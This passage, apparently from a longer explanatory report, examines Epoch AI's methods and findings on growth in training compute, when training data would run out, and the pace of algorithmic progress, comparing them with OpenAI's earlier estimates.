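According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, the group founded Epoch after the paper's success. Jaime Sevilla became its director in April 2022, according to his career profile on The Org, and the group announced Epoch that June. The seven founders were the paper's six authors and Edu Roldán, a software engineer. Neil Thompson, whose MIT team had measured in 2020 how much compute better performance required, was an adviser.

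Epoch now gives 2021 as its founding year, which includes its time as a group of volunteers. This history matters for judging the paper, because no institution backed the dataset when the group chose the models and methods.

In its announcement, Epoch AI said it aimed to clarify when and how developers would build AI that changed society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Its researchers would measure past trends and use them to choose the numbers in forecasting models. The group also continued its earlier work on parameters, and published *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) that July.

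### Choosing the models

The 2022 dataset contained 123 "milestone" models. To qualify, a model generally had to learn from data, come with experimental results and improve on the best existing performance. It also had to meet at least one of four tests of importance:

- more than 1,000 citations
- historical importance
- an important advance in performance
- use in a notable setting

These tests work poorly for new models, which have had little time to collect citations or become historically important, so Sevilla and colleagues relied on their own judgment for models from 2020 onward. This is a weakness because the recent models largely determine whether growth has slowed.

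OpenAI had looked for systems that used a lot of compute for their time, but the new criteria did not require this. The original transformer, which OpenAI left off its chart because it took so little compute to train, would easily have met them. The new series therefore comes closer to measuring important models in general than OpenAI's, which was weighted toward the largest training runs.

The group found candidates for its dataset in literature reviews, histories of the field, lists of highly cited conference papers, and earlier datasets, including three smaller databases that it merged into its own with permission.

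### Estimating their compute

When a paper did not state its training compute, the group used OpenAI's two methods to estimate it, again counting only the final training run. Sevilla told Filan that finding out which chips a developer had used, and for how long, often took "a bit of detective work."

The researchers explained each estimate in a note attached to its cell in the spreadsheet. Readers could therefore check the AlphaGo Zero calculation, which OpenAI had never published. The researchers reported that few people had suggested corrections since the dataset became public. This could mean that there were few mistakes, or that few people had looked for them.

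OpenAI had aimed for accuracy within a factor of 2 to 3. Sevilla and colleagues expected most of their estimates to be accurate within a factor of about 2, because their two methods gave results that differed by roughly that much on the papers where they tried both.

### Fitting the lines

The group fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute and calculated each doubling time from the line's slope. OpenAI had published no margin of error for its 3.4-month doubling time. Sevilla and colleagues calculated one for their results by bootstrapping, which tests how much a result depends on the particular examples in a sample. They drew a random set of models from the dataset, allowing repeats, multiplied each compute estimate by a random number between ½ and 2, and fitted a new line. They did this 1,000 times and reported the range that contained the middle 95% of the results.

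Errors in individual estimates have little effect on the doubling time. At one doubling every 5.7 months, compute doubles about 25 times in 12 years. If the estimates had drifted too high or too low by a factor of two over that time, the doubling time would change by only about a week. The choice of models is a bigger concern, and bootstrapping cannot correct for it because every random set comes from the same 123 models.

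The group also sorted models by how much compute they used compared with others from about the same time:

Z = (log compute of the model − average log compute of models from about the same time) ÷ (standard deviation of those models)

The group removed models with a Z-score below −2, which had used exceptionally little compute. Many came from less common research areas, such as poker, hide-and-seek and the cooperative card game Hanabi. The paper's text mentions five such models, but one of its plots marks seven.

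The group called recent models with a Z-score of at least 0.76 "large-scale" and the rest "regular-scale". It first picked out the large-scale models by looking at the plot, then chose a cutoff that would select them automatically. The group disclosed this, but it means the cutoff is not independent evidence that large-scale models were a separate category.

The number of models with a Z-score above 0.76 isn't evidence that large-scale models are a separate group either. If all the models belonged to a single group and the logarithm of their compute followed a bell curve, about 22% would still be above 0.76. In one of the paper's tables, 19 of the 79 models from 2016 to 2022, or 24%, were large-scale.

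### The three eras

Sevilla and colleagues divided the history of AI into the eras in the paper's title: before deep learning, deep learning from 2010, and a large-scale era that began in late 2015 and overlapped with it. Their main results were:

| Period | Models | Number | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | All | 19 | 21.3 | 17.0–29.3 | 1.5-fold |
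| 2010–2022 | Regular-scale | 72 | 5.7 | 4.3–9.0 | 4.3-fold |
| September 2015–2022 | Large-scale | 16 | 9.9 | 7.7–17.1 | 2.3-fold |

The result for 1952 to 2010 is close to Moore's law and to the two-year doubling time in OpenAI's 2019 addendum, but it is based on only 19 models from those 58 years.

The interval for 2010 to 2022 is probably too wide. A more detailed table in the same paper gives a doubling time of 5.6 months for 77 regular-scale models from that period, with an interval of 5.1 to 6.2 months. When Epoch restated its 2022 result two years later, it gave annual growth of 4.4-fold with an interval of 3.8 to 5.3, which matches the narrower range.

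OpenAI had started its modern era with AlexNet in 2012. Sevilla and colleagues preferred 2010, because researchers were already training networks on GPUs by then and had built some with more layers than AlexNet. Starting in 2012 instead changes the doubling time only from 5.6 to 5.7 months.

Compute grew at similar rates in the two largest fields, doubling every 4.8 months for language models and every 6.0 months for image models. The 13 game-playing systems varied so much that the interval for their growth rate included zero. OpenAI's chart had ended with two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, so its slope depended heavily on the field with the least regular growth.

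### Why large-scale models looked different

The large-scale era began in late 2015 with AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. According to Sevilla and colleagues, large companies had started spending far more on a few flagship projects than earlier trends suggested. By one rough estimate, AlphaStar cost $12 million. Compute for regular-scale models still grew at about the same rate as before.

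The two trends could not both have continued for long. The fitted line for large-scale models was about 1,300 times as high as the line for regular-scale models at the start of 2016, but about 30 times as high by early 2022. At those rates the lines would cross around 2027, and regular-scale models would then use more compute than large-scale ones, which is impossible by definition.

The group suspected that the slower growth of the large-scale models might be noise. It also suggested real causes, including the chip shortage, the difficulty of building large computer systems and limited budgets. Companies might also have trained larger models without publishing them.

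### The same years gave nearly the same answer

To compare their results with OpenAI's, Sevilla and colleagues fitted new lines to the period that OpenAI had covered. Their text says that it ended in December 2018, but their table uses December 2017, when DeepMind first described AlphaZero. The table below gives doubling times in months, with the number of models in brackets:

| Period | All models | Regular-scale | Large-scale |
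|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 (31) | 4.5 (24) | 3.0 (7), from September 2015 |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 4.5 (62) | 4.2 (47) | 8.7 (15) |
| September 2012 to February 2022 | 5.7 (93) | 5.7 (72) | 10.7 (19), from September 2015 |

For the period OpenAI had studied, the group used 31 models, twice as many as OpenAI, and found a doubling time of 3.7 months, with an interval of 2.8 to 6.2 months. OpenAI's estimate of 3.4 months is well within that range, so its measurement was sound for those years, though much less certain than the single figure suggested. Even in the larger sample, publication date explained only 48% of the variation in compute.

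Sevilla and colleagues offered two possible explanations for the slower growth rate over the whole period. One is that all models followed a single trend, which slowed after 2017. The other is that large-scale models began a separate trend in late 2015, while the rest continued on the earlier one. If so, OpenAI had drawn one line through two groups, starting with ordinary models and ending with large-scale ones, which made the line steeper.

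The group wrote that either covering a longer period or separating out the large-scale models was enough to explain why it found slower growth than OpenAI. Its figures support the longer period more strongly. Over the whole period, the doubling time is 5.7 months with or without the large-scale models. In the years OpenAI covered, removing those models only lengthens it from 3.7 to 4.5 months.

A simple slowdown doesn't fully explain the figures either. If compute had doubled every 3.7 months and then every 4.5 months, the doubling time for the whole period would lie between the two, but it is 5.7 months. It is longer because the trend line for the earlier years ends at about 10^21 FLOP, while the line for the later years starts at about 5 × 10^19, some 20 times lower.

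The 20-fold drop between the two trend lines at the end of 2017 comes from how the lines were fitted, not from a sudden fall in the compute that AI models used. The AlphaGo systems came near the end of the earlier period and pulled up the end of its line. Even the lines for regular-scale models have a gap of about fivefold. Lines fitted to only four or five years depend too much on which models come first and last, so the growth figure for the whole period is more reliable than the figure for either part.

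### One trend or two?

Sevilla and colleagues favored the two-trend explanation. They pointed out that a single trend had failed to predict what happened after 2017, as Lyzhov had shown. They also thought that a sharp change in funding set the large-scale models apart.

But they had only 16 to 20 such models, depending on the table, and listed 13 that could reasonably be classified either way. These included OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, and DALL-E, an image generator. They also admitted that without inside knowledge of the companies, they could not tell whether the expensive projects were a new category or continued an old trend.

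The group tested the cutoff by lowering it from 0.76 to 0.54, which increased the number of large-scale models from 20 to 32. The doubling time rose from 10.3 to 11.6 months for large-scale models and from 6.0 to 6.7 months for regular-scale models, so the growth rates are not very sensitive to the cutoff. But this test cannot show whether there were really two categories of models, because it assumes that there were. The group wrote in its conclusion that it was "not confident in the distinction between large-scale and regular-scale models".

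Looking only at record-setting models avoids the problem, because no cutoff is needed to identify them. These models are also closest to what OpenAI wanted to measure. Excluding AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, their training compute doubled every 7.5 months from 2016 to 2022, close to the rate of every 7.2 months from 2009 to 2016.

On that evidence, growth in the compute used by record-setting models hardly slowed after 2016. Removing the two AlphaGo systems increased the number of record-setting models from seven to nine, because some later models that used less compute than AlphaGo Zero then counted as records.

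The authors warned against relying on record-setting models, since a few unusual projects can determine the result. With the AlphaGo systems included, the interval for the doubling time ran from 2.3 to 19.3 months. Still, the estimates for record-setting and large-scale models both suggest that compute for the largest training runs was doubling every seven to ten months, two to three times the doubling time OpenAI had found.

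### Biases in the dataset

Most of the models came from academic papers in English. Companies published less about their commercial systems, and some papers left out details such as the training time. The group also knew that it was more likely to include large and recent models.

They expected these choices to make growth since 2010 look slower than it was. A dataset of 1,000 models would include more small experiments, whose compute seemed to be growing faster than that of the largest models. By that reasoning, a larger sample would have moved their result slightly toward OpenAI's. But when Epoch later tripled the number of estimates and added two more years of data, its growth estimate fell slightly, from 4.4-fold a year to 4.1-fold.

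Dates are another source of uncertainty. Sevilla told Filan that Epoch uses the date when a model becomes public, because outsiders often don't know when training began. He thought the models companies were testing privately could be two to four times as large as public models. A constant delay between training and release would not affect the growth rate, since it would shift every point by the same amount. But if companies began to hold models back for longer, growth would look slower than it was.

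### How Epoch revised its results

The web version of the 2022 paper now directs readers to Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, from May 2024. The update used 333 compute estimates for models released since 2010, compared with 98 in the original. Epoch recommended describing recent growth as four- to fivefold a year, for both notable models and the largest ones.

The results changed most for the largest models. Epoch dropped the cutoff of 0.76 and defined a "frontier" model as one among the ten with the most training compute when it came out. By this definition, compute for frontier models had grown 5.3-fold a year since 2010. In 2022 the group had found growth of only 2.3-fold a year for large-scale models from 2016 onward.

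Much of that difference came from the change in definition. With the old cutoff, the new data would have shown growth of 3.7-fold a year since 2010. The number of models included mattered much less, since any number from five to 20 gave growth of between 5.1- and 5.5-fold a year.

Epoch still found a slowdown, but now dated it to around 2018. Frontier compute had grown 4.2-fold a year since then, with a 90% interval of 3.6 to 4.9. Epoch left AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero out of this estimate because most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data. Including them lowered the rate to 3.3-fold a year.

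One possible explanation was that early deep learning experiments had been small compared with the computing power available, so researchers could scale them up quickly. Scaling beyond about 10^22 FLOP required large dedicated clusters and better hardware. Epoch was not confident in this explanation.

Two later models offer a simple test of the different growth rates. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020. Starting from there, each doubling time implies a different size for the largest model when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and when Google announced Gemini Ultra that December:

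| Doubling time | March 2023 (FLOP) | December 2023 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months (OpenAI, 2018) | 3 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^27 |
| 5.7 months (regular-scale models, 2022) | 2 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |
| 9.9 months (large-scale models, 2022) | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |
| Epoch's estimates for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra | 2 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |

The growth rate for ordinary milestone models predicted the compute of the largest models almost exactly, while the rate for large-scale models gave predictions that were too low by a factor of six to nine. The close match is partly luck, because it depends on starting from GPT-3, and Sevilla told Filan that the Gemini Ultra estimate could be off by a factor of five. But OpenAI's rate gave predictions that were too high by a factor of at least 15, which is too much for such errors to explain.

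Epoch has since changed its definitions again. According to the Epoch AI dataset page, a frontier model is now one that was in the top five by training compute when it was released, and a "large-scale" model is any model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. A model can also count as notable if it had over a million monthly users or cost more than a million dollars to develop. Anyone comparing Epoch's results from different years therefore has to check which models each result covers.

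The dataset has grown to more than 3,200 systems. In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that compute for notable models had grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, the same rate it found in 2022. For frontier language models since 2020, it estimates fivefold growth a year, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold, or a doubling every 4.6 to 6 months.

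## How did Epoch estimate when training data would run out?

OpenAI never published a trend for training data like the one it published for compute. Epoch published one in 2022, then estimated how much text and how many images existed and calculated when training a single model would use all of them. It first estimated that high-quality text would run out in 2024. Two years after making that estimate, it moved the date to 2028, mainly because developers had found ways to use far more text than it had assumed.

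### A unit for data

For *Trends in training dataset sizes* (2022), Pablo Villalobos and Anson Ho first had to choose a unit for dataset size, and they considered several. Counting bytes exaggerates the size of image datasets, because a very sharp picture takes up far more space than a blurry one without containing much more information. If the files are compressed first, the count depends on the compression method. Measuring the information itself seemed infeasible.

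Epoch chose to measure training data in "data points", which were words for language and speech, images for vision, and time steps for games. It counted only unique data points, so a text used twice in training counts once. A tiny image counts as much as a large one, and dataset sizes in different fields are not comparable. Epoch's counts still appear in this form in Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026).

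Villalobos and Ho collected dataset sizes for more than 200 notable models. Only language and vision had enough models for a reliable trend:

| Field | Models | Growth per year | 95% interval | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 79 | 1.7-fold | 1.5- to 1.9-fold | 16 months |
| Vision | 55 | 1.2-fold | 1.2- to 1.3-fold | 40 months |

The vision trend partly reflects researchers' habit of reusing standard datasets. About a third of the vision models from 1998 to 2016 used MNIST or ImageNet, so dataset sizes rose in jumps. The largest later dataset had 3 billion images, compared with about a million in ImageNet. Language datasets seemed to have grown faster since 2014, but Villalobos and Ho thought they had too few models to be confident.

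### How much text and how many images exist?

The supply of data is harder to measure than its use, because nobody has a list of everything people have written. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) therefore used several rough models to estimate the stock of text. One multiplied the number of internet users by 10,000 to 100,000 words per person per year. Another multiplied the number of indexed websites by 500 to 50,000 words each, which gave 10 trillion to 1,000 trillion words. Others started from recorded speech, popular platforms such as Twitter and YouTube, or Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

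They estimated high-quality text separately, from three kinds of source:

- 0.3 to 4.2 trillion words of computer code
- 0.6 to 1 trillion words of scientific papers
- 0.6 to 1.8 trillion words of digital books

In existing datasets, these sources made up 30 to 50% of the high-quality text. Taking the geometric mean of each range gives about 3 trillion words for these sources and a share of 39%. Dividing the first by the second gives about 8 trillion words of high-quality text, close to the 9 trillion that Epoch used. The inputs were uncertain. The paper's appendix includes the comment "I don't trust this estimate" about one figure for the number of books published each year.

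For images, Epoch combined photographs on social media with frames from YouTube videos, counting one image per second of usable video. It also used an outside estimate of 50 to 200 billion images for 2022. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, a summary of the study, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) recommended treating the image figures as lower bounds because they had spent less time on them.

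### When demand would catch up

Epoch projected demand for training data in two ways. The historical projection assumed that datasets would keep growing as they had in the past. The compute projection started from Epoch's forecast of the compute used in the largest training runs and applied DeepMind's Chinchilla results to calculate how much data would make the best use of it.

The historical projection for high-quality text is simple enough to reproduce:

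years left = log₁₀(stock ÷ largest dataset) ÷ (growth of datasets − growth of stock)

The largest language dataset had about 2 trillion words, so the stock of high-quality text was 4.5 times as large, a gap of 0.65 powers of ten. Datasets doubled every 15.8 months, or grew by 0.23 powers of ten a year, while the stock grew by about 4% a year, or 0.02 powers of ten. At those rates, datasets would catch up with the stock in about 3.1 years. Counting from September 2021, when Google introduced FLAN, the model that used the largest dataset, high-quality text would run out in late 2024.

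Epoch ran such calculations many times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The table shows the median year and the 90% interval, with decimals for parts of a year:

| Data | Historical projection | Compute projection |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024.5 (2023.5–2025.7) | 2024.1 (2023.2–2025.3) |
| Low-quality text | 2032.4 (2028.4–2039.2) | 2040.5 (2034.6–2048.9) |
| Images | 2046 (2037–2062.8) | 2038.8 (2032–2049.8) |

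The two methods give nearly the same date for high-quality text because it would run out so soon. For low-quality text and images, their dates differ by seven or eight years. The compute projection has low-quality text lasting longer because Epoch thought compute had grown unusually fast in the previous decade and did not expect that to continue. The same projection has images running out sooner because image datasets had grown slowly.

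These dates assumed that current trends would continue with no major gains in data efficiency. Villalobos and colleagues called that assumption "unrealistic" in their summary and did not present the dates as a forecast of when AI would stall. They estimated about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040, which was the average from a poll of some Epoch staff. Replying to a reader of *Announcing Epoch's dashboard of key trends and figures*, Epoch said that data would probably be a smaller obstacle than compute, but that this view rested more on intuition than on rigorous research.

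The study's dates got more attention than its caveats. In April 2024, *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* (Quach, 2024) reported on headlines that the largest models could run out of new text by the end of that year. The study's leader told Quach that companies would not really feel the shortage until at least the end of the decade.

### The 2024 revision

In *Will we run out of data?* (June 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues replaced the estimate for high-quality text. They now counted tokens (about 0.8 English words each) and started from the number of pages in Google's index. To estimate that number, they looked up how many results Google reported for each of 100 words whose frequency they knew from a large sample of web pages. For example, if a word appears on 1% of the sampled pages and Google reports 2.5 billion results for it, the index has about 250 billion pages. Their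 100 estimates varied widely, with a median of about 250 billion pages.

An average page had about 7,000 bytes of text, and a token takes up about four bytes:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

With the uncertainty in each input included, the median was 510 trillion, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues then made two adjustments. They assumed that 10 to 40% of web text was good enough for training, and that using it repeatedly was worth two to five times as much text. With the middle of each range, the usable stock is:

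510 trillion × 20% × 3.2 ≈ 320 trillion tokens

Epoch rounded its result to 300 trillion, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. In 2022 it had estimated about 10 trillion.

Both adjustments came from research published in 2023. The 2022 study had assumed that about half of all high-quality data came from curated sources such as books and papers, which are scarce. Guilherme Penedo and colleagues then showed that carefully filtered web pages could produce better models than curated collections. According to Villalobos and colleagues, this made the stock five times as large. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that models could train on the same text several times with little loss, which multiplied the stock by another two to five.

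Epoch also raised its estimate of demand. Across about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024, training datasets had grown 2.4-fold a year, and the largest had about 10 trillion tokens. At that rate, the largest dataset would reach 300 trillion tokens in 3.9 years, which gave an estimate of 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

The 2022 study correctly predicted demand for training data. Its starting figure of 2 trillion words, or 2.5 trillion tokens, would have grown to about 10 trillion tokens by spring 2024 at the old growth rate. The largest datasets therefore reached roughly the size of the supposed stock of high-quality text when Epoch had predicted, but developers had plenty of other text to use.

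The old 90% interval ended in 2025, before the new 80% interval began. Epoch had allowed for errors in the number of books or the growth of datasets, but not for a mistake about which text was useful. Epoch had published its assumptions and code, and later explained which assumptions it had changed, so readers could see why the date had moved. According to Fortune (2024), the new study had passed peer review for a leading machine-learning conference, while the first had been a working paper.

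### Smaller models, more data

The date also depends on how developers divide compute between the size of a model and its data. Chinchilla's results suggest about 20 tokens per parameter for the best performance at a given level of compute. With six operations per parameter for each token, that means:

training compute = 6 × (tokens ÷ 20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

But many developers "overtrain" smaller models on more data because smaller models are cheaper to run. Meta trained Llama 3-70B at about ten times Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that up to 100 times Chinchilla's ratio could maximize profits, depending on how demand for AI responded to better models.

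At fixed compute, the number of tokens rises with the square root of this ratio. Overtraining by a factor of five takes 2.2 times as much data, which brings the date forward by about a year, to 2027. Overtraining by a factor of 100 takes ten times as much data and brings the date forward to 2025.

Developers short of data could train larger models on the same text. Epoch estimated that the gains from this could match those from up to 100 times more compute before leveling off.

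### Could other data fill the gap?

Companies also have text that isn't public, in private messages and on closed platforms such as Facebook. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that including it could raise the unfiltered stock to 3,000 trillion tokens, but they thought this would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. They also doubted that anyone could use most of it, because training on private messages would violate users' privacy, much of the text was probably of low quality, and competing companies controlled it.

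Synthetic data, which AI models generate themselves, was a stronger objection. In 2024 Epoch thought synthetic data had reliably improved models only in narrow fields such as mathematics and programming. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) also describes how repeated training on unrestricted synthetic text can make models lose the rarer patterns in human writing, a problem known as model collapse.

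By September 2025, Epoch gave synthetic data much more weight. Its *AI in 2030* explains that checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so a model can generate many attempts at a problem and learn from those that pass. For DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems yielded trillions of tokens of training data. This example doesn't show that the method works as well where answers are hard to check.

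Epoch also changed its view of images and video. In 2024 it estimated that they amounted to about 1,650 trillion tokens before any filtering, roughly three times as much as the text on the indexed web, and thought they would not change its conclusions much. In 2025 it thought they might increase the public stock tenfold or more. Both views could be reasonable because text and images have no common unit. For the 2024 figure, Epoch counted an image as 30 tokens, a compromise between an estimate of about three and the hundreds that image software often uses. At 300 tokens per image, the same images and video would amount to ten times as many tokens.

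### Is the limit near?

Elon Musk claimed that developers had already used up all human data for training, and Ilya Sutskever said that the world had reached "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* rejects this view and notes that almost all current models learned mainly from the public web.

Epoch AI thought that public text could plausibly run out before 2027 but that data as a whole would last until at least 2030. The largest known training run, Grok 4's, does not appear to have come close to using all public text. If all of its 5 × 10^26 FLOP had gone into training at Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters, it would have needed about 41 trillion tokens, or a seventh of Epoch's estimated stock. With ten times as many tokens per parameter, it would have needed about 130 trillion. Using the whole stock at Chinchilla's ratio would take roughly 50 to 100 times as much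 compute as Grok 4. If compute grew fivefold a year, training runs would reach that level around 2028.

Newer research is less encouraging about repeating text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) describes up to four passes over the same text as close to lossless, after which the gains shrink quickly. *Synthetic data powering pretraining* (2026) puts the limit at about four passes for ordinary models but only two for mixture-of-experts models. If repetition only doubled the value of the text, Epoch's estimate of the stock would fall to about 200 trillion tokens, but the text would run out only about half a year earlier.

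Better training methods could have a larger effect. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained small models on 200 million tokens to imitate a future in which compute is plentiful and text is scarce. With standard methods, too many passes over the same text made the models worse, because the models fitted it too closely. This contradicts the formula behind Epoch's adjustment for repetition, in which extra passes never do harm, although Epoch had ruled out the most extreme amounts of repetition.

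Kim and colleagues then penalized large parameter values up to about 30 times as strongly as usual and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimated that this would match the best result of the standard method with about a fifth of the data. If training datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, that saving would delay the shortage by just under two years. Their projections suggest that the saving would persist with more data, but the stock of data Epoch estimated is more than a million times as large as their training set.

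Shortages may also come much earlier for some kinds of data than for others. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists high-quality code, mathematics, medical data and languages other than English as especially scarce. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of the world's web content. The Chinese government has a plan running to 2028 to build national datasets for AI.

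## How did outside estimates of algorithmic progress differ from OpenAI's?

Researchers measure progress in algorithms by how much less compute a newer model needs to match an older one. OpenAI's 2020 study estimated that this compute halved every 16 months. Epoch later estimated that it halved about every nine months for image models and every eight for language models, and its latest estimates are even faster. All these figures are very uncertain, and experiments at MIT suggest that much of the measured progress appears only when models use a lot of compute.

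### OpenAI's fixed target

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown picked one level of performance and looked for the least compute that could reach it with each year's methods. Their target was AlexNet's score on ImageNet: for 79.1% of the test images, the correct label was among the network's five best guesses. They retrained public versions of 15 image networks and noted how many passes through the training images each needed to match that score. For one more network, EfficientNet, they got the figures from its developers. They then counted operations much as OpenAI had in 2018:

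AlexNet: 0.77 billion multiply-adds × 3 × 1.28 million images × 90 passes ≈ 2.7 × 10^17

EfficientNet: 0.39 billion multiply-adds × 3 × 1.28 million images × 4 passes ≈ 6.0 × 10^15

OpenAI reported these as 3.1 and 0.069 teraflop/s-days, a unit one thousandth of a petaflop/s-day. The AlexNet figure is little more than half of OpenAI's 2018 estimate, apparently because Hernandez and Brown now counted a multiplication and an addition together as one operation. This doesn't affect the ratio, since they counted operations the same way for every network.

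The ratio is 44, or about 5.5 doublings of efficiency in the seven years from June 2012 to May 2019, which is one doubling every 15 months. OpenAI's published figure of 16 months comes from a line fitted to all six networks that held the efficiency record in those years.

Some small choices about training had a large effect on the estimated gain. AlexNet got within 0.3 percentage points of its final score after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its developers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold gain. They also made the newer networks' learning rates fall more smoothly during training, which often made those networks look two to four times as efficient.

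Progress in translation looked much faster. The transformer matched Seq2Seq, a system from three years earlier, about 20% of the way through its training:

4.0 × 10^19 ÷ (0.20 × 3.3 × 10^18) ≈ 61

A 61-fold gain in three years is a doubling every six months. But this comparison involves only two systems. The Seq2Seq figure covers several networks working together and is five times OpenAI's 2018 estimate for one of them. Hernandez and Brown warned that they had few data points.

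OpenAI's researchers thought their 44-fold estimate was probably too low as a measure of overall progress. AlexNet had done something no earlier system could do, and their method didn't count that as progress. They suggested using scaling laws to estimate how much compute older designs would have needed to reach the same performance.

Hernandez and Brown also multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in compute by the 25-fold gain in efficiency up to 2018. This gave a rough estimate of 7.5-million-fold growth in "effective compute", which counts an efficiency gain as extra hardware. Epoch's researchers adopted the concept but estimated the efficiency gain differently.

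### Epoch's statistical model

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu replaced the fixed target with an equation fitted to 124 image models. They built on data that Thompson and colleagues had collected at MIT, and used the scores and training details in the models' original papers instead of retraining the models. Hernandez was among those who commented on their work.

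Their equation predicts accuracy, the share of images for which a model's first guess is right, from its training compute, its number of training images and its year:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = a₁ + a₂ × (year − 2012) + a₃ × log(compute)

D = b₁ + b₂ × (year − 2012) + b₃ × log(images)

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Because the equation multiplies the two parts, a model with plenty of compute but too few images still does badly. The term a₃ measures how much extra compute helps, and a₂ measures how much better models use the same compute with each passing year. Dividing one by the other shows how long algorithms take to provide the same benefit as a doubling of compute:

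doubling time = 0.693 × a₃ ÷ a₂ = 0.693 × 0.154 ÷ 0.159 ≈ 0.67 years, or 8 months

Using bootstrapping, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated an average of 8.95 months, with a 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.4 months. Models also seemed to use their training images better over time, but this effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

The equation also let them compare algorithms with the other causes of progress. Better algorithms accounted for about 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50, an image network from 2015, and more compute accounted for the rest. Algorithms usually accounted for about a third or less of the improvement between later pairs of models.

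Erdil and Besiroglu gave two reasons why they estimated faster algorithmic progress than OpenAI did. They argued that AlexNet's score was low enough for old designs to reach with a little more compute, which made newer algorithms look less valuable. They also thought OpenAI's retrained versions of old networks had benefited from modern software.

OpenAI's choice of an easy target, AlexNet's accuracy, cannot explain most of the gap between its 16-month halving time and the nine months estimated in "Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision." That paper's appendix estimates that compute requirements halve every 7.7 months at 60% accuracy, slightly below AlexNet's level, and every 6.7 months at 80%. The target makes a large difference only near the best scores of the time, with the halving time falling to less than a month at 88%.

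The argument about software is stronger, but only for some kinds. Hernandez and Brown believed that their version of AlexNet started training from better initial values than the original, which would have reduced the measured gain. Code that ran calculations faster on a chip would not have affected their result, because they counted operations rather than time.

The two groups also studied different networks. Erdil and Besiroglu left out retrained networks and those designed by automated search, which OpenAI credited with part of EfficientNet's gain. But the results may not conflict, since OpenAI's estimate of 16 months is well within Epoch's interval. OpenAI published no interval, so its estimate looked more precise than Epoch's, although it was based on far fewer networks.

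### Language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied a similar method to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They compared how well the models predicted the next word in Wikipedia articles and in Penn Treebank, another standard collection of text. They took most scores from published papers but tested 25 models themselves, which requires far less compute than training them.

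The team started from the scaling law behind Chinchilla, in which a model's prediction error falls as it gets more parameters and more data. They assumed that better algorithms made each parameter and each word worth more every year, at a constant rate of growth. Training compute is proportional to parameters multiplied by data, so the two rates combine as follows:

1 ÷ (doubling time for compute) = 1 ÷ (doubling time for parameters) + 1 ÷ (doubling time for data)

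The result was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the equation by checking how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. The ten best versions together gave 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6.

The team extrapolated this progress to a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023. This number is very sensitive to the doubling time. Over nine years, doubling every 8.4 months gives a gain of about 7,400-fold, while a 22,000-fold gain requires doubling every 7.5 months. The team noted that it had not observed even a 10,000-fold gain in the data. It also found that growth in compute had contributed more than algorithms, accounting for 60 to 95% of the improvement.

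Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objected that the equation treats all developers in a given year as having equally good algorithms. A developer with better algorithms may train on more data because the investment looks promising, or on less because it is already ahead. The equation then overstates the contribution of data and understates that of algorithms, or the reverse, and more observations of the same kind would not correct the error.

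Whitfill simulated this problem using the dataset sizes and dates from Epoch's study. A true rate of progress of 45% a year could appear as 16.5% or 93%, depending on whether better developers used more data or less. Some evidence also suggested that Epoch's estimate was too high. In experiments that kept the algorithm fixed, the scaling-law exponent for data, which measures how much adding data helps, was about nine times as large as in Epoch's fit. If selection explained the whole difference, algorithms would have improved at about a ninth of the estimated rate, with a doubling time of over six years.

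Whitfill called this a first-pass estimate and noted that the results could differ for many other reasons. But Anson Ho, who had led the language study, called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026.

Whitfill also found a bug in the study's public code. Fixing it barely changed the numbers, but Epoch's interval became much wider when the team used updated data. Under the new interval, compute requirements might have fallen by a factor of anywhere from 1.5 to 64 a year.

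### Is a gain the same at every scale?

Epoch assumed in its equations that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in a small model as in a large one. A new design that halves the compute needed for a small training run would also halve it for a run a million times as large. Ho and colleagues tested some equations without this assumption, but these fitted the data slightly less well. They warned that recent innovations might bring little or no benefit to much smaller models.

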